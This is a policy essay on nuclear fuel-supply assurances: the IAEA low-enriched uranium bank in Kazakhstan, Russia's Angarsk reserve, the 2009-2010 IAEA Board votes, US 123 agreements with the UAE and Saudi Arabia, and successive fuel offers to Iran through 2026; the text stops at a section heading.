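The IAEA filled its fuel bank in 2019, sixty-six years after Eisenhower proposed a bank of nuclear material. The IAEA owns the bank's 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the kind used in ordinary power reactors, and stores it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, eastern Kazakhstan. Russia has kept a separate reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia since 2010. Both are back-ups for countries that cannot get fuel in the normal way. Several developing countries on the IAEA's Board resisted both plans, and the Board approved them only after supporters had dropped the idea that buyers should give up enrichment.

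### Getting uranium out of the bank

Suppose a country's usual supplier fails to deliver. Under the IAEA's rules, the country would go through these steps:

1. Exceptional circumstances disrupt the supply of LEU to one of its nuclear power plants.
2. Its government looks for LEU on the market, from other governments and anywhere else it can, and fails.
3. It applies to the IAEA's Director General, who checks its safeguards record. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The agency's latest annual report must have found no diversion of declared nuclear material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue there.
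4. The Director General decides whether the request meets these criteria and keeps the Board informed.
5. The country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank.
6. The Ulba plant sends the cylinders off by train.
7. A plant elsewhere turns the uranium into fuel for that particular reactor.
8. The IAEA buys replacement uranium with the money.

The buyer pays the current market price, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so the bank offers access without a subsidy. Under the supply agreement, the buyer may use the uranium only to make fuel for the power plant that lost its supply, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or re-export it unless the IAEA agrees. Rauf (2015), who had worked on verification policy at the IAEA, considered these terms stricter than any national export controls or the NSG guidelines. The eligibility rules are less strict,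 because a country needs no additional protocol and can apply even if it enriches uranium itself.

A harder problem was that some exporting governments wanted to keep their usual right to approve onward transfers of uranium they sold to the bank, which would have let them veto individual customers. Rauf reports that the agency's staff insisted on buying uranium without any condition that would defeat the bank's purpose.

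Geography limits the bank's independence too. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA signed transit agreements with Russia and China, and Russia promised not to interfere with the cargo or tax it. The French company Orano's 2019 delivery took more than four weeks, going by ship to Russia and then by train. The rest of the stock is Kazakh uranium enriched at a Russian plant, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. A country that had fallen out with Russia would have to rely on Russia's promise or arrange a route through China.

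### Ninety tonnes and 440 reactors

Ninety tonnes is enough for one full core of a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, or for three reloads, since operators normally replace only part of the core at a time. Jawerth put the world's fleet at around 440 reactors in 2021. Rauf estimated that the market supplies more than 380 reloads a year, so the bank holds less than 1 percent of what the world's reactors use each year.

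The IAEA kept the bank small partly to avoid distorting the market. An American official told Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, that the bank was for countries whose programmes were "just starting out". A country with a single reactor could run it for about three years on the whole stock, which is long enough to find another supplier. The bank would be much less useful if a large exporter cut off several customers at once. Three of them could get one reload each, and a fourth would have to wait until the IAEA had restocked.

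In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments gave another $100 million and the IAEA approved a fuel bank. The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 met the $100 million target, before the IAEA had approved the bank. Donors have provided about $150 million, which the IAEA expected to cover the uranium, the building and running costs until 2036. Kazakhstan provides the site, which Rauf reports it leases to the agency for one euro a year.

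### Angarsk and two other schemes

Russia pays for the Angarsk reserve, whose uranium the IAEA valued at roughly $250 million in 2010. If a country qualifies, Russia ships the uranium to St Petersburg, where ownership passes to the IAEA and then immediately to the customer, who has paid in advance. According to Harvey's *From Theory to Reality*, the IAEA Director General decides whether to release the uranium, and the Russian authorities have no say. But Russia has physical possession until the ship is loaded, so a country whose supply Russia had cut off would need to trust Russia to honour the agreement.

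The British scheme, based on the "enrichment bond", relies on a government's promise to license exports rather than on a stock of uranium. The Board approved it in March 2011. Britain had originally wanted buyers to have an additional protocol. Harvey thinks the Board dropped this condition because the protocol is voluntary, some countries would not accept pressure to join it, and neither fuel bank had required it. No court could punish a government that broke its promise, but refusing a buyer the IAEA had already certified would look plainly political, and Harvey expects this to discourage refusals.

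The reserve that the United States had offered in 2005 became the American Assured Fuel Supply in 2011 and has stayed in American ownership.

| Scheme | What backs the promise | Who decides | In effect since |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes owned by the IAEA | The IAEA's Director General | 2019 |
| Angarsk reserve | 120 tonnes owned by Russia until shipment | The IAEA's Director General, with Russia bound to deliver | 2010 |
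| British Nuclear Fuel Assurance | A legal promise to license exports | The Director General certifies the buyer, and the supplier's government issues the licence | 2011 |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | A stock owned by the United States | The US government | 2011 |

### The Board meeting of June 2009

In June 2009 the Board considered the NTI-funded bank, the Russian reserve and a German proposal for an enrichment plant under IAEA supervision. Supporters of the first two wanted permission to work out the details. ElBaradei assured the Board that no country would give up any rights by endorsing a bank or taking fuel from it. The Board agreed only to continue discussions.

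The fullest account of the objections comes from G-77 (2009), a statement that the Argentine diplomat María de los Milagros Donna Raballo delivered for the developing countries' bloc and China. Donna Raballo rejected any attempt to discourage a peaceful technology because of its "alleged 'sensitivity'", and called expanding a national fuel cycle the sovereign right of every state. Several practical objections followed:

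- A reactor needs finished fuel assemblies, and the bank would supply only uranium. Assemblies are usually the property of the company that designed the reactor, so a country without its own fuel factory could still be stuck.
- Many reactors run on natural uranium, which none of the plans covered. The omission made it look as though the real aim was to discourage enrichment.
- A supplier could say that it had stopped deliveries for technical or commercial reasons, which would block access to the bank. It might also use its influence inside the IAEA to stop the replacement.
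- A country would lose access if the Board was considering a report on its safeguards, even one based on mere allegations.

The bloc also disliked the donors rushing it. It said that available money did not justify starting a new activity, and it wanted the General Conference, where all members sit, to decide by consensus.

The fuel factory objection is strong, and the IAEA has never fully answered it. If only the company that built a reactor makes its fuel, and that company's government orders it to stop, the reactor can't use LEU from Kazakhstan until another company can make the assemblies. The complaint about natural uranium is weaker in practice, because reactors that run on it don't depend on the few countries that enrich. It does support the bloc's suspicion about motives, and supporters of the bank openly hoped to discourage new enrichment plants.

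Horner and Meier's *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA* covers the dispute into September. Brazil's ambassador, Antonio Guerreiro, said that countries exercising an inalienable right should not be "looked at with suspicion". South Africa's Abdul Minty was less hostile, saying that "the dialogue has just started" and noting that the Board had first discussed concrete proposals in June. Charles Curtis, then president of NTI, admitted that many governments still saw the bank as a first step towards restricting their rights, despite the assurances in the documents. They had some reason for this suspicion, since President Bush's 2004 proposal had required buyers to renounce enrichment. In May 2010, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An Uncertain Future for International Fuel Banks* still described the IAEA bank as stalled and called the developing states' concerns justifiable.

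### The votes of 2009 and 2010

The Board normally decides by consensus, so a determined minority could delay decisions considerably. But on 27 November 2009 Russia asked for a vote on its plan, which passed by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions and one member absent.

The eight opponents were Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela. A diplomat told Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, that the countries withholding support feared the plan could "erode their Article 4 rights". Pakistan had no such rights because it never joined the treaty, but it did have an enrichment programme, as did Argentina and Brazil, and South Africa had shown interest in one. At least half of the opponents therefore had an enrichment industry or a plan for one to protect, and were not the new reactor owners for whom Russia had designed the reserve. Other developing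 countries voted for the plan, including China and the G77 members Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Mongolia, Peru and Uruguay.

On 3 December 2010 the Board approved the IAEA's own bank by 28 votes to none, with 6 abstentions and Pakistan absent. The countries that had not supported Angarsk, and the two newcomers that abstained in 2010, voted as follows.

| Countries | Angarsk, November 2009 | IAEA bank, December 2010 |
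|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Venezuela | Against | Abstained |
| Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia | Against | No longer on the Board |
| Pakistan | Against | Absent |
| India, Kenya | Abstained | For |
| Turkey | Abstained | No longer on the Board |
| Azerbaijan | Absent | For |
| Ecuador, Tunisia | Not yet on the Board | Abstained |

Part of the change was in the wording. The 2010 plan stated that receiving LEU "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle, and that members could still build or expand their own plants. An American official told Horner that the document's tone came out of talks with other governments. But ElBaradei had already made the same basic promise in June 2009, and the Angarsk resolution declared that Article IV rights would "in no way be affected". Eight countries still voted against that resolution, so the more explicit wording in 2010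 probably does not explain the whole change.

American lobbying also helped. A European diplomat said the United States "did a lot of lobbying" and had learned from the Angarsk vote, when some governments reportedly withheld support because they had too little time to consider the plan. NTI had also spent months explaining its reasons to governments. The IAEA would own this bank, which may have made it easier to accept than a reserve on Russian soil.

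The same diplomat mentioned the Board's more "favorable composition". Eleven of its 35 seats had changed hands, and three of the eight opponents (Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia) had left. This turnover made the result look more harmonious, but the plan would still have passed easily if those three had stayed and voted no.

None of the eight countries that opposed Angarsk voted for the IAEA bank. The four that were still on the Board and present abstained. India did change its vote to yes, but it could not draw on the bank without accepting comprehensive safeguards, and it said it wanted to take part "as a supplier state". The American official took its vote as a sign of warmer relations with Washington. India's vote is therefore little evidence of how potential buyers saw the bank.

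### Whether the criteria were too loose or too tight

A week before the June 2009 meeting, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* that the draft criteria were too lenient because a state could meet them while hiding nuclear material or activities. The annual finding that a state has diverted no declared material does not cover material it never declared. If inspectors discovered secret uranium in 2005 and the government then placed it under safeguards, later reports could truthfully find no diversion even if the uranium's origin was still unexplained. Goldschmidt wanted the IAEA at least to confirm that it had no sign of undeclared material or activities, and preferably to require an additional protocol.

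The G77 worried that a state could lose access without having done anything wrong. It said that some past reports to the Board had responded to allegations and that others had asked governments to do more than the law required.

The final criteria were a compromise. The 2009 draft would have let a state qualify with safeguards on the bank's uranium alone, which, as Goldschmidt had pointed out, opened the bank to countries outside the NPT. The Board instead required comprehensive safeguards. It did not require the additional protocol, an omission that suited countries such as Egypt. But it kept the rule the G77 most disliked and arguably made it stricter. The draft disqualified a state if the Board was considering a "specific report" about it, while the current rule applies to any safeguards issue under consideration.

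Harvey defends the rule by arguing that a majority of the Board could dismiss a spurious accusation. But an accused country would have no protection until the Board acted. That is a weakness in an emergency reserve, though perhaps a tolerable one if the country stores a year's worth of fuel.

Goldschmidt's worry is also serious. By Holdren's figures, a state with a hidden enrichment plant could turn one year's fuel for a large reactor into about a tonne of bomb material. But most new reactor owners have no fuel factory, so they would receive finished assemblies from abroad. To enrich the uranium further, they would have to break open the assemblies and convert the pellets back into gas, while inspectors were counting the assemblies. The danger is greatest with a buyer that can take the uranium as gas and process it at home. Requiring the additional protocol only from those buyers would have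 been reasonable, and would have met much of Goldschmidt's concern without excluding Egypt.

Goldschmidt and the G77 both saw a problem with the 2009 draft's exclusion of technical and commercial disruptions, which would have required the Director General to decide why deliveries had stopped. The G77 expected suppliers to lie about their reasons. Goldschmidt doubted that the IAEA was competent to judge, because fuel contracts usually send such disputes to arbitration, which can take years. The current criteria seem to avoid most of this problem, because they require exceptional circumstances and proof that the country cannot get LEU elsewhere but don't mention the supplier's motives.

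### Seven years without a withdrawal

No state appears to have drawn on the IAEA bank as of late 2026. In August 2024 the plant that operates it reported that nobody had requested uranium since it opened (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, 2024). An IAEA team inspected the store in September 2025, and the team's leader was pleased with how the bank was working (Ulba Metallurgical Plant, *Mission complete*, 2025). A year later a Kazakh official presented the bank to the IAEA's General Conference as a contribution to fuel security, and Kemelova's article, *Kazakhstan Highlights New Stage of Nuclear Development at IAEA Conference* (2026), mentions no withdrawal.

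No one has requested fuel from the banks, even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the American and Russian restrictions on trade in enriched uranium. This is decent evidence that the market has continued to meet demand. Operators can also keep spare fuel, which power plants can easily store on site (IAEA, 2025).

The IAEA designed the bank for rare use, so seven years without use show neither that it is useless nor that it would work. No government has yet found out how fast the Director General would decide on a request, whether Russia or China would let the train through during a crisis, or who would make the fuel.

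The lack of requests also doesn't show whether the bank has achieved the main American aim of discouraging enrichment. Outsiders can't distinguish a government that decided against building a plant because of the bank from one that never intended to build one. Better evidence would be a country that had real plans for enrichment and gave them up, citing the bank. Harvey expected the fuel banks to reassure states with purely peaceful aims, but thought they would do nothing to restrain a state that wanted enrichment for prestige or as a step towards a weapon.

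John Ritch, who then headed the World Nuclear Association, doubted that the bank would ever have a customer. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, Ritch said nobody had explained why a country that governments had refused to supply despite its good record would then turn "to the same governments" through the IAEA. IAEA ownership partly answers this objection, because the uranium is already in storage and the Director General can release it without those governments' permission. But the remaining steps, from rail transport to fuel fabrication, still depend on their territory or their companies.

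### Insurance, and how much legitimacy

Supporters had different hopes for the bank. President Obama said in 2009 that access to peaceful nuclear power "must be the right of every nation that renounces nuclear weapons", quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 32*. The following year the US ambassador to the IAEA called the Board's decision "modest but important", according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA agrees on establishment of int'l nuclear fuel bank* (2010). American officials told Horner that some of the countries that voted for the bank saw it simply as an "insurance policy".

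The bank is best described as insurance. It gives a country with one or two reactors and a clean record a small extra protection, which costs nothing until the country makes a claim. The terms are also fairer than those of most other offers of nuclear access. The criteria are public, an international official applies them, and no supplier can take the uranium back over an unrelated dispute. The Board that adopted the criteria includes buyers as well as sellers.

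It is harder to argue that the bank made supply controls legitimate in the eyes of the states they exclude. By late 2010 nearly all of those states had lived under the controls for decades, and the bank did not change who writes the NSG's rules. The bank also isn't much of an access bargain. Bush's version was a real exchange, but many potential buyers rejected it. The Board then approved a bank that requires no renunciation and no safeguards beyond those NPT members already owe, so countries accept no new restrictions to qualify. The bank's main symbolic value was probably in showing that suppliers could offer help without the condition developing countries feared most. Even that did not win over Argentina, Brazil or South Africa, which all belonged to the NSG and had helped write its rules.

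## Deals in which a state gives up enrichment

A country can apply to the IAEA's fuel bank without promising anything about plants it may build later. But in bilateral deals, some suppliers have asked the buyer to renounce enrichment, and usually reprocessing, in return for reactors, fuel or political benefits. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted such terms in 2009. Saudi Arabia resisted them for more than a decade and signed an agreement without them in July 2026. Iran has turned down several offers of fuel since 2005 and has continued to claim a right to enrich even after Israel and the United States bombed its plants.

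### What a 123 agreement requires

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act allows major nuclear exports, such as reactors and fuel, only to countries that have a cooperation agreement with the United States. A "123 agreement" is not a sale. Companies still have to win contracts and get export licences. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) lists nine conditions that the partner has to meet, which for a non-nuclear-weapon state amount to this:

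- It has comprehensive safeguards, and whatever it receives stays under safeguards permanently.
- It uses nothing it receives for weapons or any other military purpose, and protects the material against theft.
- The United States can demand everything back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement.
- The partner needs American consent to pass material on, enrich it, reprocess it, or hold highly enriched uranium or plutonium that comes from it.
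- The same conditions apply to anything the partner makes with what it received.

The consent rule covers only material and equipment with an American connection. If a country buys an American reactor but builds its own centrifuges and feeds them uranium from its own mines, the United States has no say over the centrifuges under Section 123. A renunciation clause covers them too, because the state promises that no enrichment or reprocessing will take place on its territory, whoever supplied the uranium. Americans call this the "gold standard", and members of Congress often include the additional protocol in the term. Taiwan accepted a similar clause in 2014, while Vietnam's agreement of the same year records only an intention to rely on the international fuel market.

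The law requires neither the renunciation nor the protocol, so a president can drop both without congressional approval. An agreement that meets the nine conditions takes effect after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE announced in April 2008, before it had an agreement with Washington, that it would not enrich or reprocess. It needed electricity and had no fuel industry to protect. It also needed to repair its reputation, because A. Q. Khan's smugglers had used Dubai as a hub. The agreement with Washington, which took effect in December 2009, made the policy a binding commitment.

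That same month the UAE chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors at Barakah for about $20 billion. The Korean design contained American technology, so the consortium needed US cooperation to export it. In 2012 the UAE signed fuel contracts with six companies, including French, British and Russian ones, so it did not depend on the United States alone for fuel. All four reactors have been operating commercially since 2024 and produce about a quarter of the country's electricity.

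The UAE also gave up very little commercially. Barakah's capacity is about 5,600 megawatts. By the rough method used above for a national plant, an enrichment plant sized for Barakah would produce at about $168 per unit when the market price was $100, adding some $56 million a year in costs. Assuming replacement power costs 3 cents more per kilowatt-hour, the enrichment plant would pay for itself only if fuel cut-offs caused Barakah to lose a full year of output about once every 24 years. The UAE also wanted close relations with Washington for other reasons, which now include AI chips.

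The UAE's main worry was that a neighbour might hold out for better terms and get them. In a minute attached to the agreement, the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If one of those states gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and then for consultations on amending its own agreement, but it is not automatically released from its promise not to enrich.

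The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let it enrich but did not trigger the clause, which applies only to American cooperation agreements. The UAE's ambassador reportedly told a congressman that year that his country no longer felt bound by its promise, though the UAE has kept it.

### Saudi Arabia

In a 2008 memorandum with the United States, Saudi Arabia also said it intended to buy its fuel on the market. By 2023, however, its energy minister was planning the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", from yellowcake to finished fuel for export. The commercial case for making its own fuel is weaker than the UAE's would have been, since Saudi Arabia is taking bids for only two reactors of 1,400 megawatts each. In a joint publication, the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency judged some of its uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine.

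Rivalry with Iran explains more of Saudi Arabia's reluctance to give up enrichment. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that the country did not want a bomb but would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran built one. A government that thinks this way has a reason to refuse a permanent ban on enrichment while Iran enriches.

Successive American administrations asked for both the renunciation and the additional protocol, and the talks stalled over these demands. In November 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that it would not require the protocol. The two governments' energy ministers completed the signing on 22 July 2026, and President Trump sent the agreement to Congress in August.

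The agreement does not allow Saudi Arabia to enrich straight away. It provides for the following steps:

1. The two governments spend two years studying whether enrichment in the kingdom makes sense, including the proliferation risks.
2. They then have to agree in writing before anyone enriches uranium covered by the agreement.
3. The limit is 5 percent uranium-235. A second study could raise it to 20 percent.

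According to press reports cited by the Arms Control Association, the United States might build and run a "black box" plant whose centrifuges Saudi staff could not examine. If the study recommended against a plant, Saudi Arabia could reportedly pursue enrichment after ten years, alone or with another supplier. These details may be in two confidential side letters.

In place of the protocol, the IAEA would carry out extra inspections at sites where the two countries work together, usually with 24 hours' notice. These inspections would help detect any diversion of American material, but they would do much less to find a secret plant elsewhere, which is the protocol's main purpose. The Arms Control Association, in an issue brief of 30 November 2026 urging senators to reject the deal, adds that the United States has never given enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

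A transfer would also be hard to reconcile with the 2011 criteria that the United States itself had pressed the NSG to adopt. The United States could point out that the guidelines accept "appropriate safeguards agreements" until a protocol is in force, but that wording is meant for a buyer that intends to accept one.

Supporters of the U.S.-Saudi deal say that Russia or China would otherwise supply Saudi Arabia on looser terms. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) describes the deal's appeal to Washington as business for American companies and thirty years of influence over the Saudi programme. The Arms Control Association doubts the argument about Russia and China, because neither has supplied enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia so far, and Russia's state company prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel.

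As of early December 2026, the agreement was signed but not yet in force. On 1 December, Zengerle (2026) reported in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* that the Senate would vote within days on a resolution to block the agreement, but that the resolution was unlikely to succeed. AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month, though the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could obstruct it afterwards. Trump has said that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition.

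Saudi Arabia therefore got better terms by waiting than the UAE got by agreeing early. It has avoided both the renunciation and the protocol, although Washington might reply that it has so far received only a study. The UAE could now ask to reopen its agreement. South Korea, which built Barakah, is negotiating with the United States over an enrichment programme of its own. Any government offered the gold standard now has good reason to expect a better deal if it waits.

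### Seven offers to Iran

The offers to Iran differed in how much enrichment Iran would have had to stop, and for how long.

| Offer | What Iran would do | What Iran would get | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and the UK, August 2005 | Make a binding promise not to produce nuclear fuel | Assured fuel, a five-year reserve in a third country, trade and political cooperation | Iran refused within days |
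| Six powers, June 2006 | Suspend enrichment, with the suspension open to review | Help with reactors, a share in a plant in Russia, a five-year fuel reserve, trade benefits | Iran would not suspend before talks |
| IAEA fuel swap, October 2009 | Send 1,200 kg of LEU abroad in one shipment | About 120 kg of fuel for its research reactor | Iran agreed in principle, then asked for different terms |
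| Tehran Declaration, with Brazil and Turkey, May 2010 | Deposit 1,200 kg of LEU in Turkey | The same research fuel within a year | The United States and its partners rejected it |
| Nuclear deal, July 2015 | Limit enrichment and accept wider inspections | Relief from sanctions, and continued enrichment | Held until the United States left in 2018 |
| American consortium proposal, May 2025 | Move enrichment to a shared regional plant | Fuel from the plant, relief from sanctions | Iran insisted that the plant be in Iran |
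| American fuel offer, February 2026 | Stop enriching, for ten years or permanently | Free fuel, relief from sanctions | Iran refused; war followed |

### From a ban to a swap, 2005 to 2010

When the Europeans made their offer in 2005, Iran had kept enrichment suspended for nine months. It had agreed to give "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful, and took this to mean close inspection of a working enrichment plant. The Europeans thought the only convincing guarantee was for Iran to have no such plant. Iran had hidden its centrifuge work from inspectors for about eighteen years, and Russia was already due to fuel the reactor at Bushehr.

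Iran called the package an insult. Iran would have given up making nuclear fuel in exchange for promises that left much to later negotiation. The United States, whose sanctions and hostility mattered most, was not a party to the offer.

The 2006 package dealt with part of that complaint. The United States joined it, and Iran could have resumed enrichment once inspectors had resolved their questions and other governments had regained confidence. But Iran had to suspend enrichment first, and it feared that the other governments would decide when confidence had returned and could put off that decision indefinitely. The six powers feared that Iran would perfect its centrifuges during the talks. Russia separately offered joint enrichment on Russian soil, but Iran wanted to keep some of the work at home and refused. That refusal casts some doubt on the claim that Iran distrusted only the West.

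The fuel swap proposed in 2009 was narrower and more promising. A research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes was running short of fuel enriched to about 20 percent. Russia would enrich Iran's low-enriched uranium to that level, and France would make it into fuel. Iran would receive the fuel about a year after shipping the uranium and would not have to stop enriching. The shipment would have removed most of Iran's stock, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

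The plan broke down over which side would deliver first. Iran wanted to hand over the uranium in Iran, in stages, as the fuel arrived. It cited its lost Eurodif uranium as a reason not to send everything ahead. The Western governments objected that this would leave the stock in Iran longer, which defeated their main purpose. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's rivals in Tehran also attacked the deal, some of them apparently to deny him a success. In February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 percent itself.

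Brazil and Turkey then persuaded Iran to accept much of what it had refused. Under the Tehran Declaration, Iran would store the 1,200 kilograms of uranium in Turkey, retain ownership of it, and get it back if the fuel did not arrive. Iran's stock had grown by then, so the shipment would have removed only about half of it, and Iran planned to continue enriching to 20 percent. The United States dismissed the declaration and three weeks later secured new UN sanctions, which Brazil and Turkey voted against.

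Brazil felt misled and published a letter from that April in which President Obama had told Brazil's president that a transfer of 1,200 kilograms would build confidence. The American objection was technically sound, because transferring that amount would no longer achieve the original purpose. But Iranians could reasonably conclude that the terms would change whenever they accepted them.

### The 2015 deal

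The 2015 agreement lasted longer than any of the fuel offers, and it allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium. In return for sanctions relief, Iran agreed to limit its enrichment to 3.67 percent and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms for fifteen years, to run only about 5,000 simple centrifuges for ten years, and to apply the additional protocol. Fuel was a secondary part of the deal. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for natural uranium, and foreign partners were to help redesign a reactor at Arak so that it would produce less plutonium.

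Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored sanctions, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and allied militias. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In 2021 it stopped applying the protocol and enriched uranium to 60 percent.

American critics fairly objected that the deal's limits would expire, eventually leaving Iran free to build a large enrichment plant. But after three years Iran lost the benefits it had been promised, even though it was complying. That made later American promises less credible, including any promise to supply fuel.

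### The offers of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the United States reportedly proposed a consortium in which Iran and its neighbours would share an enrichment plant outside Iran. According to some accounts, Iran could have continued enriching to a low level until the plant was ready. Iran was willing to share a plant on its own soil, which would have involved foreign partners but left the centrifuges within Iran's reach. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, argued that even a hundred power stations would be useless without enrichment, because Iran would have to ask the United States for fuel. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

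Talks resumed in February 2026 with Omani mediation. American accounts of what Iran had to give up differ:

- Special envoy Steve Witkoff described ten years without enrichment while the United States paid for the fuel, according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*.
- White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that Iran would have had to dismantle its enrichment plants permanently in return for fuel, an end to sanctions and a joint civil programme with American investment, as Iran International reported.
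- Faucon, Ward and Holliday (2026), in *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence*, reported that the negotiators wanted terms that never expired.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, gave another account between rounds of talks, claiming that the Americans had not asked for zero enrichment (Reuters, *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says*, 2026).

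Iran made a counter-offer on 26 February, which Davenport (2026) describes from officials' accounts in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. Iran would pause enrichment for several years, then enrich uranium to as much as 20 percent for research reactors it planned to build. It would not accumulate enriched gas, and it would dilute its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

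American officials told reporters that the offer of free fuel had been a test, because Iran would accept it if it wanted only a civil programme. Iran's negotiators instead spoke of national right and pride, and one official said they would not give up "the building blocks" for a bomb, according to The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026). The officials also said Iran had asked to produce more than seven times the uranium it needed for medical purposes.

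Witkoff said Iran called free fuel "an assault on our dignity". Davenport adds that Iran had reason to distrust the offer because it came from a president who had left the 2015 deal and had joined in bombing Iran during talks. American fuel would also have required a 123 agreement, which Congress could have blocked. Davenport found no sign that Witkoff had raised this.

Refusing the fuel could mean that Iran wanted a bomb or that it doubted the supply would last, so the test could not show which was true. The Tehran reactor complicates both explanations because Iran already had 45.5 kilograms of 20 percent fuel for it, enough for seven or eight years. Free fuel for that reactor was therefore of little use to Iran, but Iran also had no urgent need to enrich its own. Its case for enrichment depended on the reactors it planned to build, and Davenport thinks that plan was probably too ambitious.

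Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February. After a ceasefire in April, the U.S. and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum in June. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and the two sides left the question of enrichment to a final agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. The time allowed for negotiating that agreement ran out in August.

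In November mediators proposed new terms. Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), citing the broadcaster Al Arabiya, described them as a return to the 3.67 percent limit. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future* reported that Iran sent its own proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after Washington had met seven demands. On 5 December Araghchi was still describing the June memorandum as a possible basis for talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The Saudi agreement makes these talks harder because Trump has suggested that Iran stop enriching for 15 to 20 years, while Saudi Arabia might have an enrichment plant on its soil much sooner.

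### When fuel can replace enrichment

Price does little to explain any of the three cases. Enrichment was a bad investment for all three states, and sanctions have cost Iran far more than its enrichment plants could save on fuel.

The UAE needed less trust in its suppliers than Iran did, because it could buy fuel from several countries and had no serious quarrel with any of them. Iran was asked to rely on governments that were already punishing it. The Bushehr reactor counts against the strongest version of Iran's argument that it can't depend on foreign fuel, since Russia has fuelled the reactor for years and Iran has never run it on its own uranium. A reserve of finished fuel inside Iran, delivered before Iran gave anything up, would have tested Iran's intentions better than a promise of future shipments.

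Prestige made it easier for the UAE to give up enrichment and harder for Iran. Renouncing enrichment helped the UAE build the first nuclear power station in the Arab world, which it saw as the achievement. Iranian leaders had presented enrichment as a national achievement, and after years of sanctions they could hardly trade it for something any customer can buy. This is a reason to offer such a deal early, before a government has staked its reputation on an enrichment plant. A shared enrichment plant on Iranian soil might have satisfied Iranian pride, but not the governments that feared an Iranian bomb.

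An offer of fuel does not meet the security needs of a government that wants enrichment for deterrence. The political scientist Mohammad Ghaedi told DW that Iran keeps the option of nuclear deterrence as long as its centrifuges are running. The threats meant to make Iran accept a deal probably also made that option look more valuable. The UAE met its security needs largely through its alliance with the United States. Saudi Arabia also has close ties to the United States, but it would not give up an option that Iran retained.

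Sunk investment is the easiest of the four to check, because the bombing removed much of it. Iran had one pilot cascade of 164 centrifuges in August 2005 and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. Giving them up became harder as the number grew. But in March 2026 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. Iran therefore had little to lose by pausing enrichment for several years, and it offered to do so. It still refused to give up enrichment permanently, even though it had hardly any working plant left.

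## Whether access won acceptance of the controls

Iran would not trade enrichment for fuel, but it is an unusual case. Most non-nuclear-weapon states have never built an enrichment plant and have lived under the controls for decades without a crisis. One explanation is that the promise of peaceful technology won them over. Set out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. The excluded states wanted nuclear technology.
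2. They had something the suppliers wanted and could have withheld it.
3. They had good reason to believe the promise of access.
4. They accepted the controls because of the promise, and would otherwise have refused or held out longer.

If all four hold, access won acceptance, though not necessarily legitimacy.

The argument also applies better to some controls than to others. Nearly every state has joined the NPT and so accepted its ban on weapons and its inspections. Nobody asked the excluded states to accept the suppliers' guidelines, so the only question about the guidelines is whether those states came to tolerate them.

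### What the excluded states wanted

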